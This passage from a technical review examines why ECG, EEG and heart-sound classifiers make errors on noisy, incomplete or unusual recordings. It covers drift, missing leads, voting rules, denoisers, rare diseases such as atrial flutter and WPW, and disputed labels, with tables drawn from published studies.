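| ConceptBottleneck | from labels, with intermediate findings | 72.0 | 71.5 | 42.7 | 63.5 |
| ResNet1D | from labels | 72.2 | 71.8 | 30.4 | 63.1 |
| FCN | from labels | 71.9 | 71.8 | 27.6 | 62.1 |
| HeartLang | first on 800,035 other ECGs | 68.8 | 67.6 | 21.8 | 55.2 |

Random noise lowered scores only slightly on PTB-XL but more on the smaller Georgia collection, where Inception1D fell from 61.0 to 47.9. Drift nearly reversed the models' ranking on clean recordings. ResNet1D, which had ranked second, lost 42 points, while SimCLR, which had ranked last, lost 11.

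The most likely reason is that the filter had removed all such drift from the training recordings. Training never penalized a network for reacting to a slow wave, so each network's reaction was a side effect of its design and earlier training. Results varied widely even between training runs of the same network. Inception1D's score under drift had a standard deviation of 10 points across three runs, compared with 0.1 on clean data. Earlier training on other ECGs did not reliably help, because both the best result under drift (ECGFounder) and the worst (HeartLang) came from networks that had it.

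Jia and colleagues argue that TRACE resists noise because its separate groups confine damage to one part of the network. Their results for drift do not support this well, because ECGFounder, MAE and SimCLR have no such groups and lost less performance than TRACE.

The test also exaggerates the danger of ordinary drift in three ways. The normal filter would have removed this wave, so it would reach a model only if a hospital's software prepared the signal differently from the training software. The drift was also 12.5 times as powerful as the random noise, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the type of noise from the effect of its strength. Finally, the F1 score depends on fixed thresholds, so it can collapse if drift pushes all of a model's probabilities up or down together, even if the model still ranks sick patients above healthy ones. That collapse would still be a problem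 for a hospital, but resetting the thresholds could repair part of it.

Two other results support the idea that unfamiliarity did most of the harm. Drift had little effect on Yanık's network, which had trained on artificial drift, even without a filter. *Benchmarking the Impact of Noise on Deep Learning-based Classification of Atrial Fibrillation* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracy on hospital ECGs whether or not experts had marked them as drifting. Classifying atrial fibrillation depends largely on timing, though, which drift barely affects.

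### Missing leads

Blanking two leads lowered the scores of the models in the table by 2 to 14 points. Some of that loss was avoidable, because any two of the six limb leads determine the other four. If software blanks two of the twelve leads at random, both are limb leads 23% of the time (15 of the 66 possible pairs). In those cases the recording in principle loses no information, so a model that does worse on it is reacting to the flat lines.

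In *HeartBeatAI*, Gupta, Panwar and Roy (2026) blanked one to three leads per recording. With three leads blanked, macro-F1 fell by more than 35% for a standard convolutional network and by 14% for their own. They credit a component that reweights the network's internal channels for each recording, which could let it rely on the remaining leads. The two networks also differ in other components, so the experiment does not show which component helped.

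### Noise and missing electrodes in brain recordings

An EEG has no repeating beat to average, but it has many electrodes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) tested six EEG foundation models and EEGNet, a small network with 3,400 weights, on ten datasets. The tasks included recognizing real and imagined movements, telling open eyes from closed ones, staging sleep and detecting seizures. One foundation model, BIOT, failed to learn most of the tasks, so the team left it out of the noise tests.

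The results below are for full fine-tuning, in which the researchers start from a pretrained model and adjust all its weights for the task, except for EEGNet, which they trained from scratch. They corrupted only the test recordings. In some tests they added white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, and pink noise, which is stronger at low frequencies, at levels from 10 to −5 dB. In others they silenced about half the electrodes at random, or all those over the region of the scalp where the brain activity for the task should appear. They set the silenced channels to zero and, for the four models that accept any set of electrodes, also tested removing the channels from the input.

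The table gives the loss in balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers across classes), in percentage points, averaged over eight datasets.

| Model | White noise, −5 dB | Pink noise, −5 dB | Half the electrodes zeroed | Half removed | Task region zeroed | Task region removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainOmni | 6.3 | 9.8 | 12.8 | 2.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| EEGNet | 11.9 | 12.7 | 8.4 | – | 12.4 | – |
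| LaBraM | 12.4 | 14.2 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| CBraMod | 18.1 | 18.3 | 10.8 | – | 15.4 | – |
| NeuroRVQ | 19.6 | 22.4 | 11.9 | 4.8 | 11.1 | 6.5 |
| REVE | 20.1 | 21.0 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 11.4 | 6.8 |

NeuroRVQ and REVE were the two most accurate models on clean recordings and lost the most accuracy under noise. But REVE lost the least when half the electrodes were set to zero, perhaps because its pretraining had hidden some channels. A single robustness score would therefore be misleading.

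The losses also depended heavily on the task. On one four-way movement task, NeuroRVQ lost 43 points to white noise and ended near the 25% expected from guessing. It lost only 6 points in telling open eyes from closed, where closing the eyes produces a strong rhythm over the back of the head. Below about −3 dB, most models fell to similar scores on each task, which suggests that the remaining signal limited performance there more than the model's design did.

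BrainOmni's advantage seems to come from combining electrodes. It compresses all channels into 16 sources before further analysis. On the two sleep datasets, which have only two and four channels and are not in the averages above, BrainOmni lost 41 and 51 points under white noise, about as much as the other models. This fits the argument about repetition, but the test has the same weakness as Yanık's, because Širca and colleagues generated the noise separately for each electrode, whereas real interference reaches many electrodes at once.

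Setting channels to zero hurt performance more than removing them in all four models that could be tested both ways. BrainOmni lost 12.8 points when the silent electrodes were set to zero but only 2.4 when they were left out, so most of its loss came from treating zeros as data rather than from the missing brain activity. A monitor that replaces a loose electrode with a flat line could cause the same problem.

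Leaving channels out is not a complete solution, however. In *Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models*, Steglich, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the outputs of four models with one set of electrodes, then tested them with fewer. All four models accept different layouts, but some classifiers still lost much of their accuracy. One model, REVE, gave the steadiest results when the researchers averaged its output within fixed regions of the scalp. It gave the least steady results when they used a learned summary over whatever electrodes were present, probably because the content of that summary shifts when the set of electrodes changes.

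### How voting hides failures

A heart-sound recording is usually too long for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into short windows, classifies each one and combines the results into one answer per patient. This is another form of repetition, and it can make a failing model look stable.

Take three patients with murmurs, each with nine windows, and let the majority decide.

| | Windows correct before | Windows correct after |
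|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Patient B | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Patient C | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| All windows | 17 of 27 (63%) | 15 of 27 (56%) |
| Patients correct by majority | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The model now classifies windows less accurately, yet its score for patients has tripled. Each patient's result now depends on a single window, so slightly more noise could reverse all three. Voting can also hide a steady decline in window accuracy. If each of nine windows is independently right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong for about 0.1% of patients. If window accuracy falls to 80%, window errors double, but the majority is still right for 98% of patients.

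Ladislaus, Olatunji and Buol (2026), in *The Vote Hides the Failure*, looked for such effects in two murmur detectors, HMS-Net and a BiLSTM (a network that reads a signal forwards and backwards). They used data from 942 patients in a public collection, each labelled as murmur present, absent or unknown. They compared each detector's own rule for combining windows with a plain majority vote. HMS-Net labels a recording "present" if the windows that indicate a murmur add up to at least three seconds, and labels the patient "present" if any recording is. Their main score, weighted accuracy, counts each patient with a murmur five times, each unknown case three times and each patient without a murmur once.

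Noise hurt HMS-Net's score more under a majority vote of its windows than under the detector's own "any present" rule. On clean recordings, its own rule scored 2.9 points higher than the vote. When the team corrupted 1%, 5% and 10% of the samples with isolated spikes, the gap was 7.3, 16.8 and 13.4 points, respectively. Ladislaus and colleagues interpreted the wider gap as a sign that the windows disagreed more, and that the "any present" rule masked the disagreement. The collection has no labels for individual windows, so they could not measure how many windows were wrong.

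The score may explain part of the gap. A program that labelled every patient "present" would be right for only 19% but would reach a weighted accuracy of 50%. With 10% of samples corrupted, HMS-Net's plain accuracy under its own rule was 23%. This suggests that the noise pushed the network towards answering "present" for nearly everyone, and that the rule and the weighting together made the network look partly robust.

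After further training on noisy recordings, the BiLSTM's weighted accuracy by majority vote rose in all eight comparisons, by 1.9 to 3.9 points. Under the model's own rule, which averages probabilities within each recording and takes the recording most suggestive of a murmur, it fell in all eight, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. Ladislaus and colleagues conclude that training shifted the votes without improving the individual predictions. That is plausible, and the table of three patients illustrates it, but the BiLSTM's own rule also combines many windows, so it doesn't measure individual predictions directly. The evidence is firmer that whether the training appears to help depends on which of these two reasonable rules is used to combine the predictions.

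The BiLSTM did better than HMS-Net under noise, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the two networks received quite different amounts of noise at the same nominal setting. The team added noise before each detector's own preparation steps, and those steps improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 5 to 12 dB for the BiLSTM and worsened it by 4 to 9 dB for HMS-Net.

### When cleaning the signal removes the disease

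A denoiser is a network that takes a noisy trace and produces a cleaner one. Developers commonly train it by adding noise to clean recordings and penalizing the squared difference between its output and the original. This penalty has a side effect. Suppose a fraction q of patients have an ST segment at level b, the rest have it at level a, and the noise completely hides the difference. The denoiser has to choose one output m for everyone, and its expected penalty is

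(1 − q)(m − a)² + q(m − b)²

When noise completely hides the difference between patients, a denoiser trained to minimize squared error outputs the average over all patients. If 10% of patients have an ST segment raised by 0.2 mV and the others have none, the best output is a 0.02 mV rise for everybody. The denoiser then gives a patient with a heart attack a smooth, normal-looking trace, whereas the original at least looked unreliable. When noise hides the difference only partly, the output is a compromise between the patient's own heartbeat and the typical one.

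The usual tests of a denoiser would not reveal this. *A Neural Network Approach to ECG Denoising* (2012), an early example, added recorded electrode motion to all 48 recordings of the MIT-BIH database and kept the noise for testing separate from the noise for training. It measured the error remaining in the signal and how well a program located heartbeats in it. If a denoiser flattened an ST segment, the error would rise only a little, because the change is small next to a QRS complex, and heartbeat detection would not be affected. A better test would compare diagnoses from the clean original with diagnoses from the denoised copy, especially for rare wave shapes, where the average is furthest from the truth.

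### Artifacts as clues

Some artifacts carry information. Intensive-care patients often have a tube, called a line, in an artery or a large vein, through which staff measure blood pressure and draw blood. To draw blood, a clinician turns a valve that closes off the pressure sensor. Pressure builds against the closed valve and drops when it reopens, leaving a mark shaped like a shark's fin on the pressure trace. Most software discards this mark as noise. In *Needles in Needle Stacks* (2024), Nagaraj, Goodwin and colleagues trained convolutional networks to find it, because frequent use of these lines raises the risk of infection and nurses' manual records are incomplete. An observer at the bedside provided the labels by documenting about 1,800 uses of arterial lines. The team included other artifacts, such as patient movement, among the negative examples so that the networks would learn this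 specific shape. A children's hospital in Toronto has run the networks on live data.

Here the artifact was the target, but in a model with another purpose it could become a misleading shortcut. Patients with a line in a large vein tend to be sicker, and staff use those lines often, so a network trained to predict deterioration could learn to rely on how often blood is drawn. It would score well at the hospital that supplied its data and worse on a ward where staff use the lines differently, or when software removes artifacts before the network receives the signal.

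The EEG benchmark probably contains an example of this. In a public dataset of imagined movements, the useful signal should come from electrodes over the brain's movement areas. Silencing those electrodes lowered EEGNet's score by 2.3 points, while silencing electrodes at the forehead and the back of the head lowered it by 5.8. All five foundation models showed the same pattern. Širca and colleagues attribute it to eye movements, which produce large voltages at the forehead and had already been found in this dataset. If they are right, the models were relying partly on eye movements, and their accuracy would drop for a user who imagined the same movement while looking straight ahead.

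## Clean recordings of unusual disease

A model can misread a trace that contains no noise. It may have trained on too few examples of the disease, or the disease may be missing from its list of classes. The disease may also resemble something more common. And one label often covers ten seconds of signal when the abnormality lasts only one or two.

### Too few examples

Rare diseases contribute little to the penalty that training reduces. Suppose a disease appears in 1 recording in 472. A network that ignored the trace and always gave the disease a probability of 1/472 would have an average penalty of

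−(1/472) log(1/472) − (471/472) log(471/472) ≈ 0.015

Perfect detection would reduce this penalty to zero, so training can lower it by at most 0.015 per recording for this disease. For a condition present in half of the recordings, the same calculation gives 0.69, about 46 times as much. A network that learns all 71 PTB-XL labels together therefore reduces its penalty fastest by getting the common ones right.

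Even a network that has learned the rare disease well will often miss it. Suppose a certain wave shape is 100 times as common in patients with the disease as in everyone else. The odds of disease start at 1 to 471, and finding the shape raises them to 100 to 471, a probability of 18%. That probability is correct, but with a threshold of 50% the network will report no disease, even in patients who have it.

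Developers often respond by multiplying the penalty on sick cases by a weight w. If q is the true probability of disease for a given trace, training then minimizes

−wq log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and the best output satisfies p/(1 − p) = w × q/(1 − q). With w = 471, the patient above gets a probability of 99%, but so does every healthy person with the same wave shape. In this ideal case, the weight multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Patients keep their order, and the effect is the same as lowering the threshold. The weight adds no information about what the disease looks like.

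Training data for unusual diseases can be very scarce. *Advancing Few-Shot Pediatric Arrhythmia Classification with a Novel Contrastive Loss* (2025) gives an extreme example, a children's dataset with six rhythm classes. The dataset has 37,048 seconds of normal rhythm and 53 seconds of the rarest class, tachycardias (abnormally fast rhythms), a ratio of 699 to 1. With less than a minute of signal, a network has little chance of separating the features of the rhythm from those of the few children who had it.

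*Angular Gaussian Supervised Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Electrocardiogram Arrhythmia Diagnosis* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training on ECG data in which some arrhythmias are rare. The method corrects for how common each class is and creates altered copies of the training ECGs while protecting the 7–25 Hz band, where most of the QRS complex lies. The largest gains came in rare or unstable rhythm classes, as one would expect if a shortage of examples had limited performance on them.

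Like accuracy, a weighted F1 score can hide a model's failure on a rare condition, because it averages the classes in proportion to their size. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025) tested seizure detection on 966,845 short stretches of EEG without a seizure and 3,011 with one. A foundation model called Neuro-GPT had the highest weighted F1 score, 0.995, but its balanced accuracy was 0.500, the same as guessing.

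### Diseases missing from the list

According to *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (2026), classifiers can detect only the kinds of abnormality in their training data. The arithmetic of the last layer makes this worse. If only one class can be true, the network computes a score zᵢ for each class and converts it to a probability:

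pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A softmax classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores. With two classes, scores of 10 and 5 give the first class a probability of 99.3%, and so do scores of −5 and −10, even though the lower pair could come from a disease that resembles neither class. A model that computes each class's probability separately can give every class a low probability, but a user may mistake that for a healthy result.

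Designers can add a class for everything else, but that class will include both healthy people and patients. For example, one AF detector for chest straps sorts readable signal into one class for AF and atrial flutter and another for all other rhythms. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast and often dangerous rhythm from the lower chambers, belongs in the same class as a normal heartbeat, so the model could classify it correctly and still give no warning. Some researchers withhold diseases from training to test whether a separate program can flag them as unfamiliar.

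Altering the list also changes which answers count as errors. Two hospitals may code the same finding under different names, so a model can recognize the finding and still be marked wrong because the labels differ.

### Diseases that look like something else

Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, compared a commercial 12-lead recorder's automatic readings with cardiologists' readings of the same ECGs in 526 patients. About 39% of the automatic readings were wrong. Several of the published examples involve patterns that resemble each other. The device labelled one patient's paced rhythm as atrial flutter with a block in the right bundle branch, the pathway that carries impulses to the right ventricle, and another's as a block in the left bundle branch. A pacemaker can activate the ventricles from an unusual place, which widens the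 QRS complex much as a block does. The device also labelled the normal pause after an early ventricular beat as a failure of conduction from the atria. Its software probably used hand-written rules, since Kraik and colleagues urge manufacturers to adopt AI, but a trained network also has to distinguish these similar patterns.

Disease can also produce signals that look healthy. *ArrythML* (2026) describes a small network for wearable devices that compresses each beat, reconstructs it, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. The network missed some ventricular beats whose QRS complexes were only moderately wide. It also missed early beats from the atria, because it uses only shape, and these beats have an almost normal shape and can be recognized only by their timing.

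An unusual wave can mislead the software that locates heartbeats before diagnosis. In *Peak-Detector*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with about 3 billion weights to pick R waves from a list of a trace's peaks and troughs. In one MIT-BIH segment, the model picked an S wave, the dip after the R wave, because it was deep enough to resemble an upside-down R wave. In another ECG, the long-established Pan–Tompkins program mistook a large T wave for an R wave. These are single examples, so they do not show how common the errors are.

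Both mistakes can affect the diagnosis. If a heart beats exactly once a second and a program counts each T wave as an extra beat 300 milliseconds after the R wave, the gaps between beats alternate between 300 and 700 milliseconds. In Halvaei and colleagues' test for irregular rhythm, 16 of the 28 pairs of gaps then differ, although the heart is regular. Mistaking the S wave for the R wave affects the measured rhythm less but shifts the beat's position by a few hundredths of a second. In the *DeepArrhythmia* experiments, Li and colleagues shifted beats by similar amounts, which harmed the labelling of supraventricular beats most. The F1 score fell by 0.137 for ventricular beats and by 0.020 for normal ones.

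### Atrial flutter on a chest strap

*A Deep Neural Network for Interpreting Wearable Electrocardiogram Data in Atrial Fibrillation* (Rantula, Lipponen and colleagues, 2026) measured errors on an unusual rhythm and on unreadable signal in the same recordings, so the two kinds of error can be compared directly.

Atrial flutter is a relative of atrial fibrillation (AF) in which an electrical wave circles the atria, typically about 300 times a minute. The ventricles often respond at a fixed fraction of that rate, such as every second circuit. The heartbeat can then be regular, without the irregularity that AF detectors rely on most. The remaining sign is a low, sawtooth-like wave between the QRS complexes, which barely shows in some leads. Missing flutter matters because guidelines recommend a similar approach to blood-thinning treatment for both rhythms.

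The team recruited 127 patients at a Finnish emergency department who were due for treatment to restore a normal rhythm, and excluded 11 because of technical problems. Of the remaining 116, 99 had recent AF and 17 had recent flutter. Each patient wore a one-lead consumer chest strap and a three-lead Holter monitor (a portable ECG recorder) at the same time. A physician determined the rhythm from the Holter recording and marked chest-strap signal as unreadable if poor quality lasted at least ten seconds. The team collected 466.3 hours of paired signal.

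The network was trained on 15,816 recordings, including some from 3,180 patients with AF or flutter, but none of the recordings had only one lead. It takes three leads as input, so the team copied the chest-strap signal into all three inputs and did not retrain the network. The network labels each ten-second segment as AF or flutter, another rhythm, or unreadable. Further software then discards any AF or flutter episode shorter than 30 seconds. The table gives the results in hours.

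| Network's label | AF on the Holter | Flutter on the Holter | Other rhythm on the Holter | Unreadable to the physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF or flutter | 191.5 | 13.4 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| Other rhythm | 2.6 | 10.2 | 214.1 | 1.9 |
| Unreadable | 4.9 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 21.6 |
| Total | 199.0 | 24.0 | 219.0 | 24.5 |

Sensitivity was 96.2% for AF and 55.8% for flutter, counting hours labelled unreadable as misses. The network labelled most of the AF it missed as unreadable (4.9 of 7.5 hours). Of the 10.6 hours of flutter it missed, it labelled only 0.4 unreadable and the other 10.2 as a rhythm that was neither AF nor flutter.

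The next table counts the hours in which the network gave the wrong rhythm or gave any rhythm for a signal the physician found unreadable.

| Type of signal | Hours recorded | Hours with such a label | Rate | Share of all such labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, AF | 199.0 | 2.6 | 1.3% | 16% |
| Readable, flutter | 24.0 | 10.2 | 42.5% | 65% |
| Readable, other rhythm | 219.0 | 0.06 | 0.03% | 0.4% |
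| Unreadable | 24.5 | 2.9 | 11.8% | 18% |

Unreadable signal was four times as likely as readable signal to get such a label (11.8% against 2.9%), but it accounted for only about a fifth of these labels because there was little of it. Flutter took up about as many hours as unreadable signal but produced three and a half times as many of the labels.

Even the figure for unreadable signal may be too high, because the network may have labelled some of the 2.9 hours correctly. The Holter monitor was still running when the chest-strap signal failed, so the true rhythm may be known for those hours, but the published table does not compare it with the network's labels.

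This balance would be different in other settings, because all of these patients had AF or flutter and most lay in bed during the recording. Without the flutter hours, unreadable signal would account for about half of these labels. At the rates in the table, unreadable signal would produce as many of these labels as readable signal if it made up about 20% of a recording, compared with 5.3% here. Recordings from active people wearing a strap at home could well be 20% unreadable.

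Rantula and colleagues are probably right to attribute the poor result on flutter partly to the single lead, which gives less information about the atria than the three leads used in training. Their table gives little support for their other suggestion, that noise may affect flutter more than AF, because the network labelled only 1.7% of flutter time unreadable, compared with 2.5% of AF time and 2.2% of time in other rhythms.

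The physician judged the quality of the chest-strap signal but did not try to diagnose flutter from it. Some of the 10.2 hours may therefore be clean signal in which no expert could have seen the flutter waves. Such a trace is unreadable for diagnosing flutter, in the sense used here, although nothing is wrong with the recording.

The flutter sensitivity is also less certain than its reported 95% interval of 54% to 57.6% suggests. That interval was calculated as if each short segment were separate evidence, but the segments come from fewer than 20 patients, and one patient's flutter looks much the same from minute to minute. The network detected at least some flutter in 13 of 16 episodes, with an interval of 57% to 93%.

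None of this shows in the overall scores. Accuracy was 94.4% and kappa was 0.90.

### Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome

People with Wolff-Parkinson-White (WPW) syndrome are born with an extra electrical connection between the atria and the ventricles. Impulses that travel through it activate part of the ventricles early, which shortens the PR interval, widens the QRS complex and gives it a slurred start called the delta wave. The connection can lead to dangerously fast rhythms, but the delta wave is small and doctors often miss it.

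Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, combined PTB-XL with a larger Chinese collection. Of the 66,951 recordings, 142 showed the WPW pattern. Altman kept 14 of these for a single final test and 13 for occasional checks, leaving 115 for development. The system averages the rankings of two detectors built from decision trees. One uses the shape of a typical beat, and the other analyses the start of the QRS complex at several frequencies. During development, each recording's score came from a model that had not trained on it.

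The system found 80 of the 115 cases, with 25 false alarms among more than 53,000 recordings. In the final test, it found 8 of 14 cases, with 3 false alarms among 6,699 recordings. The AUROC was 0.950, so most of the missed cases still ranked above most healthy recordings. But healthy recordings are so numerous that lowering the threshold to catch those cases would also flag many healthy ones. The number of cases the system finds therefore depends on how many recordings a clinician is willing to check.

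| Recordings flagged per 1,000 | Share of WPW cases found | Share of flagged recordings with WPW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 43.5% | 90.9% |
| 2.0 | 69.6% | 75.5% |
| 5.8 | 80.9% | 30.0% |
| 99.9 | 93.0% | 2.0% |

These figures come from the development data, where Altman also chose the features, so they are probably optimistic.

To test whether having too few cases limited performance, Altman retrained both detectors on random subsets of the 115. The measure was average precision, which is about 0.002 here for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The typical-beat detector rose from 0.317 with 12 cases to 0.715 with all 115, and the last dozen cases added 0.027. The other detector's score had levelled off. A convolutional network trained on the raw signal did no better than the typical-beat detector, and pretraining it on unlabelled ECGs did not reliably improve it. But Altman worked on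 one laptop and the network had only about 63,500 weights, so a large foundation model might do better with the same 115 cases.

Altman then looked for reasons behind the 35 misses but could establish very little. The Chinese collection, which supplied 21 of them, lacks the extra information needed to explain them. That left 14 misses in PTB-XL to compare with 43 detected cases.

The median QRS width was 103 milliseconds in the missed cases and 140 in the detected ones, according to the commercial ECG software measurements included with PTB-XL. Of twelve comparisons, only this one remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The difference suggests that the missed patients had a mild form of the pattern, in which the extra connection barely widens the QRS complex. Such a trace is close to normal, so this similarity may explain the misses as much as the rarity of the pattern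 does.

A popular open-source program gave the opposite result, measuring wider QRS complexes in the missed cases (136.5 milliseconds against 96.0), though the difference was not significant. The delta wave blurs the start of the QRS complex, which interferes with the software's measurement. Without the commercial measurements, Altman could have reported a plausible but wrong explanation.

A second condition may have hidden WPW in some of the missed patients. Five of the 14 missed patients had another condition that distorts the QRS complex, against 2 of the 43 detected ones, but this difference was not significant after the correction. Altman also tested whether the missed recordings were mislabelled, since no human had confirmed most of PTB-XL's WPW labels. The system missed 9 of the 44 unconfirmed cases and 5 of the 13 confirmed ones, so doubtful labels do not seem to explain the misses.

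Labels explained some of the false alarms. Five of the 25 carried a separate code for ventricular pre-excitation, the early activation that produces the WPW pattern, and a sixth carried a WPW code marked as only 50% likely, though Altman had counted all six as healthy.

### One label for a brief abnormality

Many datasets give each ten-second ECG a single set of labels without recording when the abnormality occurs. In *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters*, Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) show how this can go wrong. They trained a convolutional network on PTB-XL's five broad groups and reviewed some of its errors. In one recording, three beats came early from the ventricles and the rest of the trace was normal. The reference label was conduction disturbance, but the network classified the recording as normal.

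The network had detected the three beats. When Boubekki and colleagues grouped its internal responses by similarity, those beats fell in a group associated with conduction disturbance. They argue that "normal" was not necessarily wrong, because it described most of the strip.

Many networks average over time in their last layers, which reduces the effect of noise but makes this kind of error more likely. Suppose a filter outputs 1 for each abnormal beat and 0 for each normal one. In a strip of 12 beats, the average is 1 if all are abnormal, 0.25 if three are, and 0.08 if only one is. A threshold suited to persistent disease will therefore miss brief disease. Taking the highest response instead of the average would catch a single abnormal beat, but a single burst of noise could then cause a false detection.

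Boubekki and colleagues also found two recordings labelled normal in which clinical review showed signs of a heart attack. The network had flagged both as abnormal, one as a heart attack with a probability of 99.9%, but both counted as errors in its score.

The same problem is worse in EEG, where a recording can last twenty minutes or more and an abnormality a second or less. Developers usually cut the recording into windows and give every window the label of the whole recording. A network then trains on many normal-looking windows labelled "abnormal", learns to give abnormal signs too little weight, and misses patients with abnormal EEGs. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2024) cites the low sensitivity of earlier systems as evidence. One of the best had a sensitivity of 81.3% and a specificity of 96.9%.

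Zhu and colleagues added a second model that learns how to combine the windows' results instead of averaging them. On a public test set of 150 normal and 126 abnormal recordings, their best version reached 99.0% accuracy. It made two or three errors in each of five runs, always by classifying one of the same three abnormal recordings as normal.

A clinical neurophysiologist reviewed all three misclassified recordings and found equivocal evidence in each for epileptiform discharges, the brief spikes that suggest epilepsy. Unusually slow activity in two recordings and an abnormal response to flashing light in the third also supported the "abnormal" label. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network relied heavily on the discharges and so failed where they were debatable. Three recordings are too few to prove this, but the review did trace the errors to borderline disease rather than to oddities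 in the data.

The result depends on an unusually tidy test set. Its makers chose recordings for their relevance to the task and agreed on the labels as a panel. On a larger and more varied collection, with labels that software extracted from clinical reports, accuracy was about 87%, within the 82–88% range of agreement between human experts.

### Brain recordings from an unfamiliar source

A common disease can also become unfamiliar when the patients, the equipment or the recording procedure change. Kastrati and colleagues tested this on several public EEG datasets for Parkinson's disease. They compared three foundation models with two simple statistical methods that use hand-designed features, such as the power in each frequency band. One test used recordings from across the datasets, and another used a dataset that the models had not trained on. The table gives balanced accuracy, where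 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Type | Parkinson's, all datasets | Parkinson's, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | simple | 0.648 | 0.596 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | simple | 0.658 | 0.654 |
| BENDR | foundation model | 0.529 | 0.615 |
| Neuro-GPT | foundation model | 0.687 | 0.673 |
| LaBraM | foundation model | 0.656 | 0.673 |

Kastrati and colleagues conclude that simple models often remain competitive, particularly when the clinical setting changes. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the unseen dataset had recordings from just 26 patients and 13 healthy controls. Classifying one more patient correctly would raise balanced accuracy by 0.019, which is the entire gap between linear discriminant analysis and the two best foundation models. None of the five models did well on either test, so the change of dataset was not the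 main difficulty.

Changing the electrodes reduced accuracy far more. Linear discriminant analysis sorted sleep recordings into six categories with a balanced accuracy of 0.671, while BENDR and Neuro-GPT scored 0.169 and 0.166, about the level of guessing. The recordings shared no channels with the two models' original training data. The team had to assign channels to BENDR's inputs arbitrarily, so the inputs received usable brain signals, but from different channels than in training.

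## Why errors collect in unreadable recordings

Models usually make more mistakes as recordings get worse. In *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection* (2025), for example, a classifier that separated atrial fibrillation from normal rhythm became less accurate as a computed quality score fell. Five causes can produce this pattern, and each can be tested separately. Noise may destroy information the model needs, experts may disagree about the right answer, the model may have to give an answer every time, its developers may have left such recordings out of training, and sicker patients may produce worse recordings. Even if the error rate on unreadable recordings is very high, most errors may still occur in other recordings, because unreadable ones are usually a small minority.

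### How a minority comes to hold many errors

Suppose a share u of the recordings is unreadable, and a model errs on a fraction a of those and a fraction b of the rest. The unreadable recordings then hold this share of all its errors:

ua / (ua + (1 − u)b)

If 5% of 10,000 recordings are unreadable, and a model has an error rate of 40% on those and 3% on the others, it makes 200 errors on the 500 unreadable recordings and 285 on the 9,500 readable ones. The unreadable recordings then account for 41% of the errors. This figure depends heavily on the share of recordings that are unreadable. With the same error rates, unreadable recordings would account for 12% of the errors if they made up 1% of the collection, and half if they made up 7%. The unreadable share of home recordings can fall in this range. In *Telephone training to improve ECG quality in remote screening for atrial fibrillation*,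 software flagged 3.7% of 1,127,264 ECGs as poor, though a reader could probably still use some of those.

The share drops quickly once the model is allowed to decline to answer. The table assumes that the model declines at random within each group, so its error rates on the remaining recordings stay at 40% and 3%.

| What the model does | Errors, unreadable | Errors, readable | Share held by unreadable |
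|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 200 | 285 | 41% |
| Declines 80% of the unreadable | 40 | 285 | 12% |
| Also declines 5% of the readable | 40 | 271 | 13% |
| Declines 80% of the unreadable, and each refusal counts as an error | 440 | 285 | 61% |

The last row shows the effect of the scoring rule. *Comparative analysis of 6-lead and single-lead consumer-grade electrocardiograms* counted five ungradable single-lead recordings, 1% of the total, as incorrect. Overall accuracy was 96.9%, which corresponds to about 15 errors, so roughly a third of the errors came from this rule alone.

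### Lost information

Let P(k) be how common rhythm k is, and P(x | k) the probability that a patient with that rhythm produces the trace x. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the rhythm once the trace is known:

P(k | x) = P(k) P(x | k) / Σⱼ P(j) P(x | j)

If noise has wiped out the heart's signal, the trace x is equally likely under every rhythm k. P(x | k) then cancels in Bayes' rule, leaving P(k | x) = P(k). Even the best possible classifier can use only how common each rhythm is, and if it must answer, it makes the fewest errors by always naming the most common one.

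*AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* (Clifford, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a large set of home ECGs in which 72% of the test recordings with a rhythm label were normal, 20% showed another rhythm and 8% showed AF. If unreadable recordings have the same mix, a program that always answers "normal" is wrong on 28% of them and misses every case of AF. A program that guesses at random in those proportions is wrong on 44%.

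Lost information alone would produce an error rate of 28%, which can be compared with a model's actual error rate. The comparison requires knowing the true rhythm from another source, such as the clean recording before noise was added or a second recorder worn at the same time. If the model's error rate is about 28%, lost information probably explains its errors. If the rate is well above that, like the 40% in the example, the model does worse than a program that ignores the trace, so something else must be adding errors. A rate below 28% means that the trace still holds information, even if an expert could not use it.

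### Disputed labels

Errors in the reference labels can make a model look worse on poor recordings than it is. Suppose a test has two possible answers, the model is right with probability m, the label is right with probability r, and their mistakes are independent. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

mr + (1 − m)(1 − r)

When a model is right on 95% of recordings (m = 0.95) and 99% of the labels are right, the measured error rate is 5.9%. When 80% of the labels are right, it is 23%. The model seems to make about four times as many errors on the badly labelled recordings, though it is equally accurate on both kinds. If noise misleads the model and the expert in the same way, their mistakes are not independent, and the measured accuracy can instead be too high.

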